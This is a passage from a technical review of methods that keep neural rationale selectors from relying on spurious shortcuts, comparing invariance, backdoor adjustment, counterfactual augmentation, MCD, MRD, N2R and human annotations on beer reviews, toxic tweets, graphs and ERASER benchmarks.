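| Aspect | 10 words: invariance / best rival | 20 words: invariance / best rival | 30 words: invariance / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 29.43 / 9.50 | 53.48 / 14.47 | 60.70 / 29.29 |
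| Aroma | 32.36 / 32.57 | 42.62 / 35.81 | 53.75 / 48.02 |
| Palate | 24.86 / 21.40 | 48.00 / 22.63 | 33.87 / 28.18 |

The gains were largest for appearance, where RNP had mostly selected text about something else. For aroma with ten words, the new method only tied with the three-player method. The new method's precision never exceeded 58% and was 26.5% for palate with 30 words, so the selector still picked a lot of text about other aspects.

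### Where environments come from

For the beer reviews, the two environments were the quarter with the most predictable ratings and the next quarter. Like Lei and colleagues' decorrelation, this split requires knowing the shortcut and having separate ratings. RNP did not have this information, so the comparison partly measures how much that information helps.

*Invariant Rationalization* suggests the brand of beer as another environment, because some brands look better and others have a better palate. This would work only if the same description of a smell leads to the same rating for every brand. If reviewers rated a famous brand more generously, the real reason for a rating would violate the constraint too.

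The method also needs the shortcut's strength to vary between environments. If the comma matched the label in 80% of reviews in both halves, knowing the environment would not help predict the label once the comma was known. The penalty would be zero, leaving only RNP's objective. A random split has the same problem, since the shortcut is about equally strong in each part.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) objects that training with environments addresses only a limited set of shortcuts chosen in advance. It cites a theoretical result that it is nearly impossible to split a dataset so that this training removes every non-causal feature.

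A cue created by the selector can also pass a comparison across environments. If the selector keeps a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones in every environment, the rationale predicts the label equally well in all of them.

### Dialect and insults in toxic-language detection

In some applications, people already know which groups a classifier treats unfairly, and can use those groups as environments. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, using 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. Classifiers trained on such data often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority or use African American English.

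They trained two versions. One used a word list to divide the tweets into four environments: inoffensive mentions of minorities, offensive terms for minorities, other offensive words, and none of these. The other used an automatic dialect classifier to divide them into African American, white-aligned, Hispanic and other English. The table shows the share of non-toxic tweets in each group that the models flagged as toxic.

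| Non-toxic tweets with | Ordinary classifier | Word-list environments | Dialect environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive mentions of minorities | 8.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Offensive terms for minorities | 81.0% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Other offensive words | 63.4% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| African American English | 16.9% | 19.6% | 14.0% |

Overall F1 for the labels fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. The effect on African American English depended on the choice of environments, with errors becoming less common with dialect environments but more common with word-list environments.

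The comparison somewhat favours the invariance models because, for these, Chuang and colleagues picked the saved version with the fewest false positives among those with nearly the best F1 on the development data. The causal assumption is also doubtful. If annotators judged the same insult more harshly in one dialect, the relation between the real reason and the label would differ between environments, and the method could discard the real reason.

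The rationales were not clearly better. In some harmless tweets, the selector left out misleading words such as "bullshit" but kept verbs such as "keeps" and "blame", which hardly explain why a tweet is harmless. It tended to select nothing in tweets that were easy to recognise as non-toxic. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to harmless words not predicting the label stably, but an empty rationale can also signal the label to the predictor.

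### Swapping the rest of the input

When no natural environments exist, a method can create variation by recombining parts of different inputs. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges and can represent things like molecules. In the paper's artificial dataset, each graph is a motif (a cycle, house or crane) attached to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel). The motif alone determines the label, but each motif appears mostly with one base in the training data, which makes the base a shortcut.

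The method assumes that the causal part of a graph determines the label, and that the rest adds no information once the causal part is known. Training works as follows:

1. The selector scores the edges and keeps a fixed share as the supposed causal part.
2. The method combines this part with leftovers from other graphs and keeps the original label.
3. It computes the prediction loss for each combination.
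4. Training minimises the average loss plus λ times the variance of the losses across leftovers.

Suppose a selected house has a loss of 0.2 with each of three bases, while another selection has losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Both average 0.2, but the second selection's losses have a variance of 0.02, which adds a penalty of 0.02λ. The unselected part affects the loss during training because a separate classifier uses it to modify the prediction. At test time, the model predicts from the selected part alone.

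When 90% of the training graphs paired the motif with its usual base, the method was 39.9% accurate on test graphs that paired motifs and bases at random. Ordinary training reached 33.6%, about chance for three classes. Without the variance penalty, accuracy was 37.1%, so recombination accounted for more than half of the gain. But the rationales remained poor. On average, only 19% of a graph's five highest-scoring edges belonged to the true rationale, compared with at most 15% for the rival methods.

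The assumption fails for shortcuts that are effects of the label, like the overall verdict in a beer review. In the artificial dataset from *Invariant Rationalization*, X₂ adds information about the label even when X₁ is known, so selecting only the cause leaves out some of that information. The swap also relies on the selector's division of the graph. If the selector picks the tree as the causal part, the method keeps the tree and swaps the house. In Wu and colleagues' artificial graphs, the motif always determines the label, so it is also the best predictor, and the experiment doesn't test shortcuts that predict better than the cause.

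### Adjusting for a common cause

Some shortcuts arise because a third variable, a confounder, influences both the shortcut and the label. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) gives the usual definition of a confounder as a variable that causes the outcome, is associated with the supposed cause, and is not a consequence of that cause.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) gives a numerical example with four binary variables. Applied to beer, U could be the quality of the brewing, X_A a good smell, X_T a good taste and Y the smell rating. U is 1 half of the time, X_A and X_T each match U with probability 0.9, and Y matches X_A with probability 0.9. Taste has no effect on the smell rating, but X_A matches X_T in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so a beer that tastes good gets a good smell rating with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1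 = 0.756.

Backdoor adjustment removes this correlation by averaging over the confounder:

P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σᵤ P(Y=y | X=x, U=u) P(U=u)

Here do(X=x) means setting X to x from outside instead of observing that X equals x. Whatever the taste, the rating is good with probability 0.82 when U is 1 and 0.18 when U is 0. Each value of U has probability 0.5, so the adjusted probability of a good rating is 0.50 for any taste, which correctly shows that taste has no effect.

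The calculation requires knowing U. In *Interventional Rationalization*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a hidden "context prior" influences both the text and the selection, and they use the set of possible labels in its place. In one of their examples, a court case, a man died after a fistfight. The correct charge is manslaughter, but intentional homicide is more common and often appears with words about violence and death, so a model may choose the more common charge and ignore the evidence of negligence.

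Their method learns a vector for each label. To score a word, the selector adds these vectors to the word's representation, weighted by their similarity to the word and by how common each label is. The predictor makes a similar adjustment, because the rationale can include shortcuts when its target length is longer than the real reason.

They trained on the original beer reviews, with their natural correlations. With about 10% of the text selected, the F1 scores were:

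| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Invariance method | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| DARE | 51.3 | 47.5 | 38.4 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |

DARE, an earlier method from the same group, has no backdoor adjustment, yet it scores within four points of the method that does on every aspect. The comparison with RNP, which scores low, therefore makes the adjustment look more important than it probably is.

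The theory also gives the method only limited support. Averaging over labels removes the confounding only if the labels capture everything relevant about the hidden common cause, and a positive or negative label carries very little information about how a beer was brewed. Adjusting for anything the supposed cause affects also violates the backdoor criterion, and in Yue and colleagues' causal graph, the text affects the rationale, which affects the label.

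The final formula depends only on a word's representation and fixed label frequencies. An ordinary selector with an extra layer could compute the same score, so the adjustment doesn't by itself prevent the selector from using a shortcut. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* also objects that confounders are usually absent from the dataset and very hard to measure. Yue and colleagues note that their approach doesn't work for continuous ratings, which have no fixed set of labels.

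### Removing one word at a time

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, alter the rationale instead of the dataset. They want each selected word to be both sufficient and necessary, meaning that the predicted label should be correct with the word and change without it. They score each word by the probability that both conditions hold while the rest of the selection stays the same.

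Nobody can observe the same review's label both with and without a word, so they need three assumptions:

- Consistency: choosing a selection from outside gives the same label as observing that selection.
- Ignorability: the text contains all the relevant information, so no hidden factor affects both the selection and the label.
- Monotonicity: switching a word to the wrong choice never turns a wrong label into the right one.

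If monotonicity holds, the score equals the probability of the correct label with the word minus the probability without it. For example, if removing "lovely" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is 0.30. If monotonicity fails, this difference, or zero if it is negative, is still a lower bound on the score. During training, the method samples some of the selected words, removes each in turn and measures how the predictor's output changes. The training objective rewards both high scores and accurate predictions.

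Zhang and colleagues tested this on beer reviews with a planted punctuation mark that matched the label 80% of the time. The table shows each method's rationale F1 and how often it selected the mark.

| Method | Aroma: mark selected | Aroma: F1 | Palate: mark selected | Palate: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 18.4 | 55.7% | 18.6 |
| Invariance method | 40.3% | 27.9 | 7.2% | 22.5 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 37.9% | 37.8 | 3.0% | 23.8 |

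F1 for aroma improved considerably, but the method still selected the mark in more than a third of the reviews. The invariance method had never selected the mark in the film reviews, where the mark's strength varied between environments. Here the strength was fixed, which may explain the worse result, although the texts and networks also differed.

The score measures only a word's effect on the predictor. If the predictor has learned to rely on a comma, removing the comma changes its output, so the comma counts as necessary. Even a perfect predictor doesn't solve this. In the artificial dataset from *Invariant Rationalization*, the label is 1 with probability 0.988 when X₁ and X₂ are both 1. Removing either one lowers this to 0.9, so the cause and the shortcut both score 0.088.

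Zhang and colleagues' simulation avoids this case because its shortcut is a noisy copy of one of the two causes and therefore adds nothing once both causes are present. Their beer results also show that a high necessity-and-sufficiency score is not the same as resistance to shortcuts. FR, which uses a shared encoder, scored lowest on the ordinary reviews but selected the planted mark much less often than RNP. Zhang and colleagues' method also takes a lot of computation on long texts, since every removed word requires another prediction.

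### Rewriting the reviews

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered reviews to the training set to weaken the shortcut. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022), Plyler, Green and Chi tested whether this could improve selectors without human help. They trained a selector, used text generators to rewrite the passages it picked to support the opposite label, and trained a second selector on both the original and rewritten reviews.

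The review "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" has a positive label for smell. If the selector picks the first sentence, the rewritten review is "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic", with a negative label. Praise for the taste now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the smell rating. If the selector picks the second sentence by mistake, the rewritten review is "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", again with a negative label. The comment about smell, which is the real reason for the rating, then no longer predicts the label, but the shortcut, the comment about taste, still does.

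The method therefore assumes that the real reason is the most informative part of the text and that the first selector usually finds it. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) repeats the process, using each new selector to create the next set of altered reviews. It replaces the selected sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, rather than generating new text. The replacements come from reviews that the model classified correctly and with high confidence.

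Their equations show how repetition can help. Suppose the real reason matches the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, and the selector picks the wrong sentence in 27% of reviews. They assume that replacement sentences have the same error rate. In the combined data, the real reason keeps 73% of its advantage over guessing, and the shortcut keeps 27%:

- The real reason matches the label in 50% + 0.73 × 40% = 79% of reviews.
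- The shortcut matches it in 50% + 0.27 × 35% = 59% of reviews.

The gap grows from 5 to about 20 percentage points, so the next selector should make fewer mistakes and produce better altered reviews. By the same equations, the two cues tie when the selector is wrong 53% of the time. Plyler and Chi prove that if the error rate starts below a threshold, it approaches the rate expected without a shortcut. If it starts above the threshold, the process moves towards data in which only the shortcut predicts the label.

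They tested selectors that keep one sentence per review. The table shows average precision over three runs, with standard deviations for the repeated version.

| Aspect | RNP | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer, smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer, palate | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel, location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
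| Hotel, service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

The gain for smell is large and consistent. For palate and cleanliness, results varied so much between runs that the averages are little help in predicting the result of a single run. The process stopped within five rounds in every experiment, but each round involves training several selectors.

In an experiment with restaurant reviews written by a language model, two of three runs settled on sentences about food and the third on another aspect. Plyler and Chi hadn't specified which aspect should determine the label, so neither choice was strictly wrong. But if a shortcut predicts the label better than the real reason does, the first selector will tend to pick the shortcut, and each round of rewriting will then make the real reason less informative.

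## Can a different selection criterion replace maximum mutual information?

Repeated rewriting still relies on a selector trained with the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, and the invariance method adds a constraint to the same criterion. Wei Liu and colleagues have proposed three criteria that replace MMI in the selector's objective. None requires environments or knowledge of which shortcuts a dataset contains.

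### Minimum conditional dependence

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* starts from the premise that once we know all the causes of a label, the rest of the text should provide no further information about it. Its criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore selects the rationale Z that leaves the label Y as independent as possible of the unselected words.

The argument uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the beer example with a hidden common cause, good brewing improves both smell and taste, but only smell affects the smell rating:

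taste ← brewing → smell → smell rating

Taste predicts the rating because information passes along this path. D-separation is a rule for working out from a graph which variables become independent once we know others:

- A variable in the middle of a chain (a → b → c) or a fork (a ← b → c) blocks the path if we know its value.
- A variable where two arrows meet (a → b ← c) blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of one of its effects.

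If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent. Here, knowing the smell blocks the only path between taste and the smell rating. With the probabilities used earlier, if we know only that a beer tastes good, the probability of a good smell rating is 0.756. Once we know that the beer smells good, the probability is 0.9 whatever the taste.

The paper's theorem assumes that the label has no effect on any part of the text. Under that assumption, Z d-separates the label from the rest of the text if and only if Z contains all the label's direct causes. The whole review also meets this condition, so the length penalty has to remove the text that isn't a direct cause.

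The assumption suits datasets in which annotators read a finished text and then label it. It fits BeerAdvocate less well, because the smell sentence, the overall verdict and the rating all follow from the reviewer's opinion of the smell. The verdict can therefore still be correlated with the rating through that opinion, even when the smell sentence is known.

To estimate the dependence, training alternates between two steps:

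1. The predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale and also from the full text.
2. With the predictor frozen, the selector minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictor's output for the full text and its output for the rationale, plus the usual penalties for length and broken-up selections.

Suppose the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 from the full review. A rationale that yields 0.60 gets a penalty of 0.33 bits, and one that yields 0.90 gets no penalty. A rationale that yields 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.21 bits, because it makes the review look more clearly positive than the full text does. If the label is positive, this last rationale would score best under RNP, so the two methods can train the selector to favor different rationales for the same review.

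### Is this really a different criterion?

Averaged over the data, the difference disappears. If the predictor is as good as possible for both kinds of input, the expected divergence is

E[ KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z) ) ] = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)

The selector can't change H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains after reading the full text, so minimising the divergence means minimising H(Y|Z), as MMI does. The two criteria rank every selection in the same order, and the theorem about direct causes also applies to MMI. Any advantage of MCD must come from how it trains the networks, such as the softer targets or the predictor's exposure to full texts.

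The independence condition also does not rule out a cue created by the selector. If the selector's choice of tokens encodes everything it has inferred about the label, the rest of the review adds no information about the label, and the divergence is zero. In practice, MCD still resisted such codes fairly well. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* repeated the test in which a palate selector starts out keeping the first token only in positive reviews. With an initial code that was about 75% accurate, MCD reached a rationale F1 of 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR (the shared-encoder method) and 8.8 for RNP. Training the predictor on full reviews probably helped, because full reviews of both classes include the first token. FR later failed Hu and Yu's harder version of this test at much lower code accuracies, so MCD's result may not hold in harder tests.

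### Judging a selection by what it leaves behind

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* argues that MCD still rewards shortcuts. A selector lowers its loss by moving from irrelevant words to a shortcut, such as praise for the taste, and may then get stuck there. Methods that add a penalty for shortcuts have to balance it against MMI. If the penalty is too weak, shortcuts still score better than irrelevant words, and if it is too strong, irrelevant words can compete with the true cause.

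The proposed alternative looks at the text that remains after the selection is removed. Let C be the cause, S a shortcut and N plain noise, meaning words unrelated to the label. If C d-separates the label from everything else, then

P(Y|C,S) = P(Y|C,N) = P(Y|C,S,N)

Removing either the shortcut or the noise leaves the cause in the text, so the label probabilities stay the same. Removing the cause changes them. The criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), chooses the selection whose removal changes the probabilities most:

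maximise KL( P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z) )

Here X₋Z is the text without the selection. The predictor trains on full texts and on these remainders, and the selector is then trained to increase the difference between the predictor's outputs for the two.

The following table applies both criteria to the brewing example, where taste is the shortcut. All values are in bits and follow from the probabilities given earlier. The selector maximizes the value for MMI and MRD and minimizes it for MCD.

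| Selection | MMI | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant word | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Smell and taste | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

For single features, MRD works as claimed, scoring taste no higher than an irrelevant word. MMI and MCD score taste higher than an irrelevant word, but all three criteria rank smell above taste. In this graph, MRD therefore makes the right answer simpler to reach but doesn't change it.

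The last row shows a drawback of MRD. Once the selector has taken the smell, the taste is the best remaining evidence about the rating, and removing it too raises the MRD score by 0.20 bits. Adding the taste does not improve the MMI or MCD score. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the selection is exactly one of cause, shortcut or noise. An MRD selector that can select more text than the cause would therefore fill the extra space with shortcuts.

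This follows from MRD's similarity to the older three-player method. With ideal predictors, MRD's score equals H(Y|X₋Z) − H(Y|X), so the selector maximises the loss of a predictor that reads only the dropped words. The three-player method adds the same objective to MMI, with the same effect on shortcuts. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* acknowledges the resemblance but argues that earlier methods used the dropped words only to make rationales more complete.

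Repeated evidence causes another difficulty. Suppose a review contains two remarks about the smell that each match the label 90% of the time and are independent given the label. Removing one lowers the information about the label by only 0.21 bits, while removing both lowers it by 0.74 bits. If the remarks were exact copies, removing one would have no effect, and a selector with room for only one would get no credit for choosing either.

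MRD gives the selector little reason to signal the label. If the selector picks only a full stop, all the real evidence remains in the text and the score is close to zero. However, MRD never trains the predictor on rationales alone, so getting RNP's guarantee that dropped words had no effect on the prediction requires training another predictor on the selected words.

### Applying both criteria to X₁, X₂ and X₃

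The artificial dataset from *Invariant Rationalization* is a harder test because it violates the assumption behind both theorems. In this dataset, X₁ causes the label, the label causes X₂, and X₃ depends on X₁ and X₂.

| Selection | MMI | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, the cause | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| X₂, an effect of the label | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| X₃ | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.74 | 0 | 0.21 |
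| X₁ and X₃ | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

If only one feature can be selected, MCD, like MMI, doesn't favor any of the three. If two can be selected, it favors X₁ together with X₂. No other variable can block the direct link from the label to X₂, so X₂ still provides information about the label when X₁ is known. MCD therefore penalizes leaving X₂ out, even though X₁ is the only cause.

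MRD does better in that it rejects X₃, because X₁ and X₂ together contain everything that X₃ reveals about the label. But it scores X₁ and X₂ equally, since removing either one loses the same amount of information. When selecting two features, it scores every pair equally, including X₂ with X₃, which leaves out the cause.

If the label copies X₁ with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the tie becomes an error. Removing X₁ then loses 0.09 bits of information about the label and removing X₂ loses 0.18, so MRD selects X₂, the effect of the label. This case isn't unusual, because many beer reviews contain a sentence like X₂ that gives the overall verdict. Neither MCD nor MRD uses the environments that could reveal the error.

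### The size of a representation

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, begin with a different criticism of MMI, that once the selector has found most of the real reason, the rest adds little information. In the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half alone shows that the writer is pleased, so a selector that has one half gains almost nothing by adding the other.

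They measured this by giving a trained RNP predictor gold rationales from aroma reviews, with some of the words replaced by random words from elsewhere in the same review. Once about 60% of the words were gold, adding more improved accuracy and loss only slowly. But the norm of the predictor's internal representation kept growing, and grew faster as the share of gold words rose. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers that the encoder produces for a text.

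Their method, N2R (norm to rationale), uses this norm as the selector's objective:

- The selector minimises −log ‖Enc(Z)‖, which means making the representation of the rationale as large as possible.
- The predictor minimises its cross-entropy on the rationale, as in RNP.

The idea comes from research on detecting inputs unlike a network's training data. A trained layer often responds to only some input directions. Its output is large when the input matches one of them and near zero when the input is perpendicular to all of them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a layer whose weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) produces (1, 1, 1), which has a norm of 1.73, while (0, 0, 0, 1) produces only zeros.

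They also derive that the norm should grow in proportion to the share of useful information in the input. The derivation covers only a single linear layer. It assumes that every useful dimension contributes equally and that unfamiliar input behaves like random noise, and they concede that the first assumption may not hold. Their text experiments use recurrent networks and BERT, so the derivation is at best a rough guide for those models.

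More importantly, the label doesn't appear in the selector's objective. It affects the selector only through what the predictor has learned, and the predictor learns from whatever the selector picks. If early selections contain praise for the taste, the predictor learns to respond to such praise. The norm for that text then grows, which trains the selector to keep choosing it. The norm measures what the network can use, which can include a shortcut. The probabilities of X₁, X₂ and X₃ therefore don't determine which one N2R would select, because the selection also depends on the network's weights and where training starts.

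The table shows average rationale F1 over five random seeds, with about 15% of the text selected. The strongest competing method overall was the one that trains an attacker against the predictor.

| Data | RNP | RNP with attacker | N2R | N2R and MMI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
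| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The gains for appearance and cleanliness are well above the variation between seeds, which was about two points or less. For aroma, RNP's standard deviation was 10.4, so that comparison means little. Despite the paper's title, the best results come from adding the norm to MMI rather than replacing MMI. Liu and colleagues attribute this to MMI giving a stronger signal early in training and the norm giving a stronger one later.

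These beer reviews are the decorrelated ones, so they hardly test resistance to dataset shortcuts. An experiment with bird photographs is more relevant. The task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the gold rationale was the outline of the bird. N2R's F1 was 49.1, compared with 35.0 for RNP. In the published example, RNP selected a small part of the bird and a lot of water, while N2R selected the whole bird. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't vary how strongly the background predicted the label, and it compared N2R's selector only with RNP's.

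### How large are the gains?

MCD's original results look impressive, but *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* copied the RNP scores it compared against from the paper on backdoor adjustment. On beer reviews with their natural correlations and about 10% of the text selected, MCD's F1 for appearance was 63.9 and RNP's was 23.6. When largely the same group ran RNP itself a year later for *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, the comparison came out differently. The table gives F1 at the same selection length, with standard deviations over five seeds where available.

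| Data | RNP, copied scores | RNP, new runs | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 23.6 | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 65.7 ± 1.1 |
| Beer, aroma | 37.6 | 43.5 ± 21.7 | 65.8 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 1.9 |
| Beer, palate | 24.0 | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 63.5 ± 1.9 |
| Hotel, location | – | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 52.7 ± 2.4 | 54.4 ± 1.6 |
| Hotel, service | – | 43.1 ± 0.5 | 44.7 ± 1.3 | 46.3 ± 1.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | – | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 36.6 ± 0.5 |

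MCD's lead over RNP shrinks from 40 points to four for appearance, and from 29 points to less than one for palate. MCD keeps a large lead for aroma, but RNP's scores there varied so much that some runs must have failed while others did well. These results fit the conclusion that MCD has the same optimum as MMI and mainly makes training more reliable.

The new runs also cast doubt on other remedies whose baselines were the copied scores. Backdoor adjustment scores 54.6 for appearance and 40.2 for palate, which is worse than a well-tuned RNP. The invariance method looks even worse, at 36.2 for appearance, but that score came from the earlier experiments and might also rise with better tuning.

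MRD's headline gain of "up to 10.4%" over MCD is the difference for palate in the table. The median gain across the six datasets and three selection lengths is just under two points. When the selector keeps 30% of the text, the gains on the three beer datasets are only 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 points. We would expect this if MRD selects shortcuts once it has room for extra text, but it is also harder for any method to outperform another when the selector keeps much more text than the gold rationale contains. On hotel cleanliness with 10% of the text selected, RNP with added noise scored 37.6, ahead of MRD.

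The three proposals have five authors in common, and all rely on the same few hundred annotated reviews per aspect, so their results are far from independent. Ruggeri and Signorelli provide an outside test of MCD, on the hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain. They compared it with FR, MGR and G-RAT. MCD had the lowest rationale F1 of the four at both selection lengths:

| Target share of text | FR | MGR | MCD | G-RAT |
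|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 ± 14.6 | 28.1 ± 11.0 | 21.2 ± 15.0 | 40.4 ± 3.3 |
| 22% | 31.2 ± 2.6 | 29.4 ± 4.8 | 27.9 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 1.6 |

The large variation at 10% makes the order of the first three uncertain, but G-RAT was clearly ahead. These results suggest that MCD's stability on beer reviews may not carry over to other data. They don't refute the beer results, because short social media posts differ a lot from beer reviews and a rival group may tune a method less carefully than its inventors would. The results for MRD and N2R come from Liu's own group.

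Work from 2026 still uses the maximum mutual information objective. Dai and Goebel train their selector with a prediction loss and a length penalty. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) addresses the shortcut problem in graphs. It defines the goal as finding the part of a graph that has the most mutual information with the label, within a limit on that part's size or on how much it reveals about the whole graph.

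## How much do human annotations and pretrained language models help?

Most of the remedies so far give the selector no information about which words people accept as reasons. Human-annotated (gold) rationales provide this information directly, and even a few of them change the training problem considerably.

### Learning from marked words

When every training text has a gold rationale, the selector can learn to classify each word separately. Let m̂ᵢ be 1 for a gold word and 0 for any other, and let pᵢ be the selector's keep probability. The selector then minimises the binary cross-entropy:

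L_select = −Σᵢ [ m̂ᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − m̂ᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

The gradient on each word's score is pᵢ − m̂ᵢ. If an annotator marked "lovely smell" in the invented review "lovely smell but flat head", and the keep probabilities are the same as before, the gradients are −0.40 and −0.50 for the marked words and +0.20, +0.40 and +0.30 for the others. A single step then makes both marked words more likely to be kept and the other three less likely. In the earlier example, RNP's two sampled masks made "but" more likely to be kept by chance.

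In the supervised scheme that Yue and colleagues describe, the total loss is L_select plus the predictor's cross-entropy on the full text. Selecting a shortcut outside the gold rationale raises L_select, even if the shortcut predicts the label well. But the predictor still reads the shortcut, so this training can remove it from the rationale while the prediction still relies on it.

In the semi-supervised scheme, the selector and predictor first train with the supervised loss on a small annotated set, then with RNP's loss on the much larger remainder. In the second phase, the annotations affect the model only through the weights learned in the first. If adding the remark about a lukewarm reception to the rationale lowers the prediction loss, training pushes the selector to add it, and no term penalises the departure from what annotators marked. Yue and colleagues also set the target length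 slightly above the average length of the gold rationales, which leaves room for such additions.

### Using annotations to find shortcuts

Yue and colleagues therefore use the annotated texts a second time, to look for shortcuts. Their method, SSR (shortcuts-fused selective rationalization), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary unsupervised pair on the texts without annotations.
2. Run its selector on the annotated texts, and mark every selected word outside the gold rationale as a potential shortcut.
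3. Keep only runs of three or more such words.
4. Train the predictor to treat these runs as uninformative.
5. Optionally, add copies of the annotated texts in which other words replace the runs.

In the lukewarm review, step 3 keeps the seven words about review sites. It drops "was a", which the selector also picked, because that run is only two words long.

The simpler of the two versions of step 4 adds a loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal label probabilities and the predictor's output for the shortcut. With two classes, this loss is 0.51 when the predictor gives one label a probability of 90% and zero when it gives each label 50%. The attacker method uses a similar loss, but without annotations. In SSR, the selector and the predictor share one encoder across both phases, so training the predictor on annotated texts can also affect selection in texts without annotations.

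The other version tries to supply shortcuts for texts without annotations. An extra predictor learns to predict the label from the shortcuts alone, and an "imitator" learns to produce the same internal representation from the full text. During the unsupervised phase, the frozen imitator produces a "virtual" shortcut for each new text, and the predictor's final layer learns to give every label equal probability for it. This training covers every text, but only through that one layer.

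For step 5, Yue and colleagues tried two ways of replacing shortcut words. One uses random words from the whole dataset. The other uses the closest match to each shortcut word in the most similar text, skipping gold words. Random words should break the link between the shortcut and the label, but similar words may preserve it, since a "tepid" response predicts a bad review about as well as a "lukewarm" one.

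### What a quarter of the annotations achieves

Yue and colleagues tested SSR with BERT on five ERASER datasets, using gold rationales for 25% of the training texts. Each table cell gives the label score, then the rationale F1.

| Method | Texts annotated | Film reviews | MultiRC | BoolQ | Clinical trials | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0% | 87.0 / 28.1 | 57.7 / 23.9 | 62.0 / 19.7 | 46.2 / 8.9 | 71.3 / 25.4 |
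| Semi-supervised | 25% | 89.8 / 30.4 | 63.3 / 55.4 | 57.3 / 43.0 | 46.1 / 25.1 | 82.6 / 40.7 |
| SSR, equal probabilities | 25% | 94.3 / 33.2 | 62.8 / 56.2 | 60.8 / 47.6 | 46.8 / 26.8 | 86.8 / 46.6 |
| SSR, imitator | 25% | 90.0 / 34.6 | 64.2 / 57.0 | 58.2 / 43.8 | 50.4 / 31.3 | 87.1 / 47.0 |
| SSR, imitator and both replacements | 25% | 90.5 / 37.4 | 64.5 / 53.1 | 60.3 / 49.1 | 47.1 / 33.4 | 88.0 / 48.5 |
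| Supervised | 100% | 93.6 / 38.2 | 63.8 / 59.4 | 61.5 / 51.3 | 52.3 / 16.5 | 83.6 / 68.9 |

Human annotations account for most of the improvement in rationales on every dataset except film reviews. On the other four datasets, annotating a quarter of the texts raised rationale F1 by 15 to 32 points, and training against shortcuts with SSR then added 0.8 to 6.3 points. On film reviews, annotations added only 2.3 points and SSR added 2.8 or 4.2.

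The clinical trial results are hard to interpret. Full supervision unexpectedly produced worse rationales than partial supervision. The models read at most 512 tokens, while these reports average several thousand, so truncation may have removed much of the marked evidence.

Yue and colleagues conclude that SSR with replacements performs about as well as the best fully supervised method. That is nearly true for film reviews and BoolQ, but the supervised methods score more than 20 points higher on FEVER. The information-bottleneck method of Paranjape and colleagues reached 63.9 on FEVER with the same share of annotations, well above any version of SSR.

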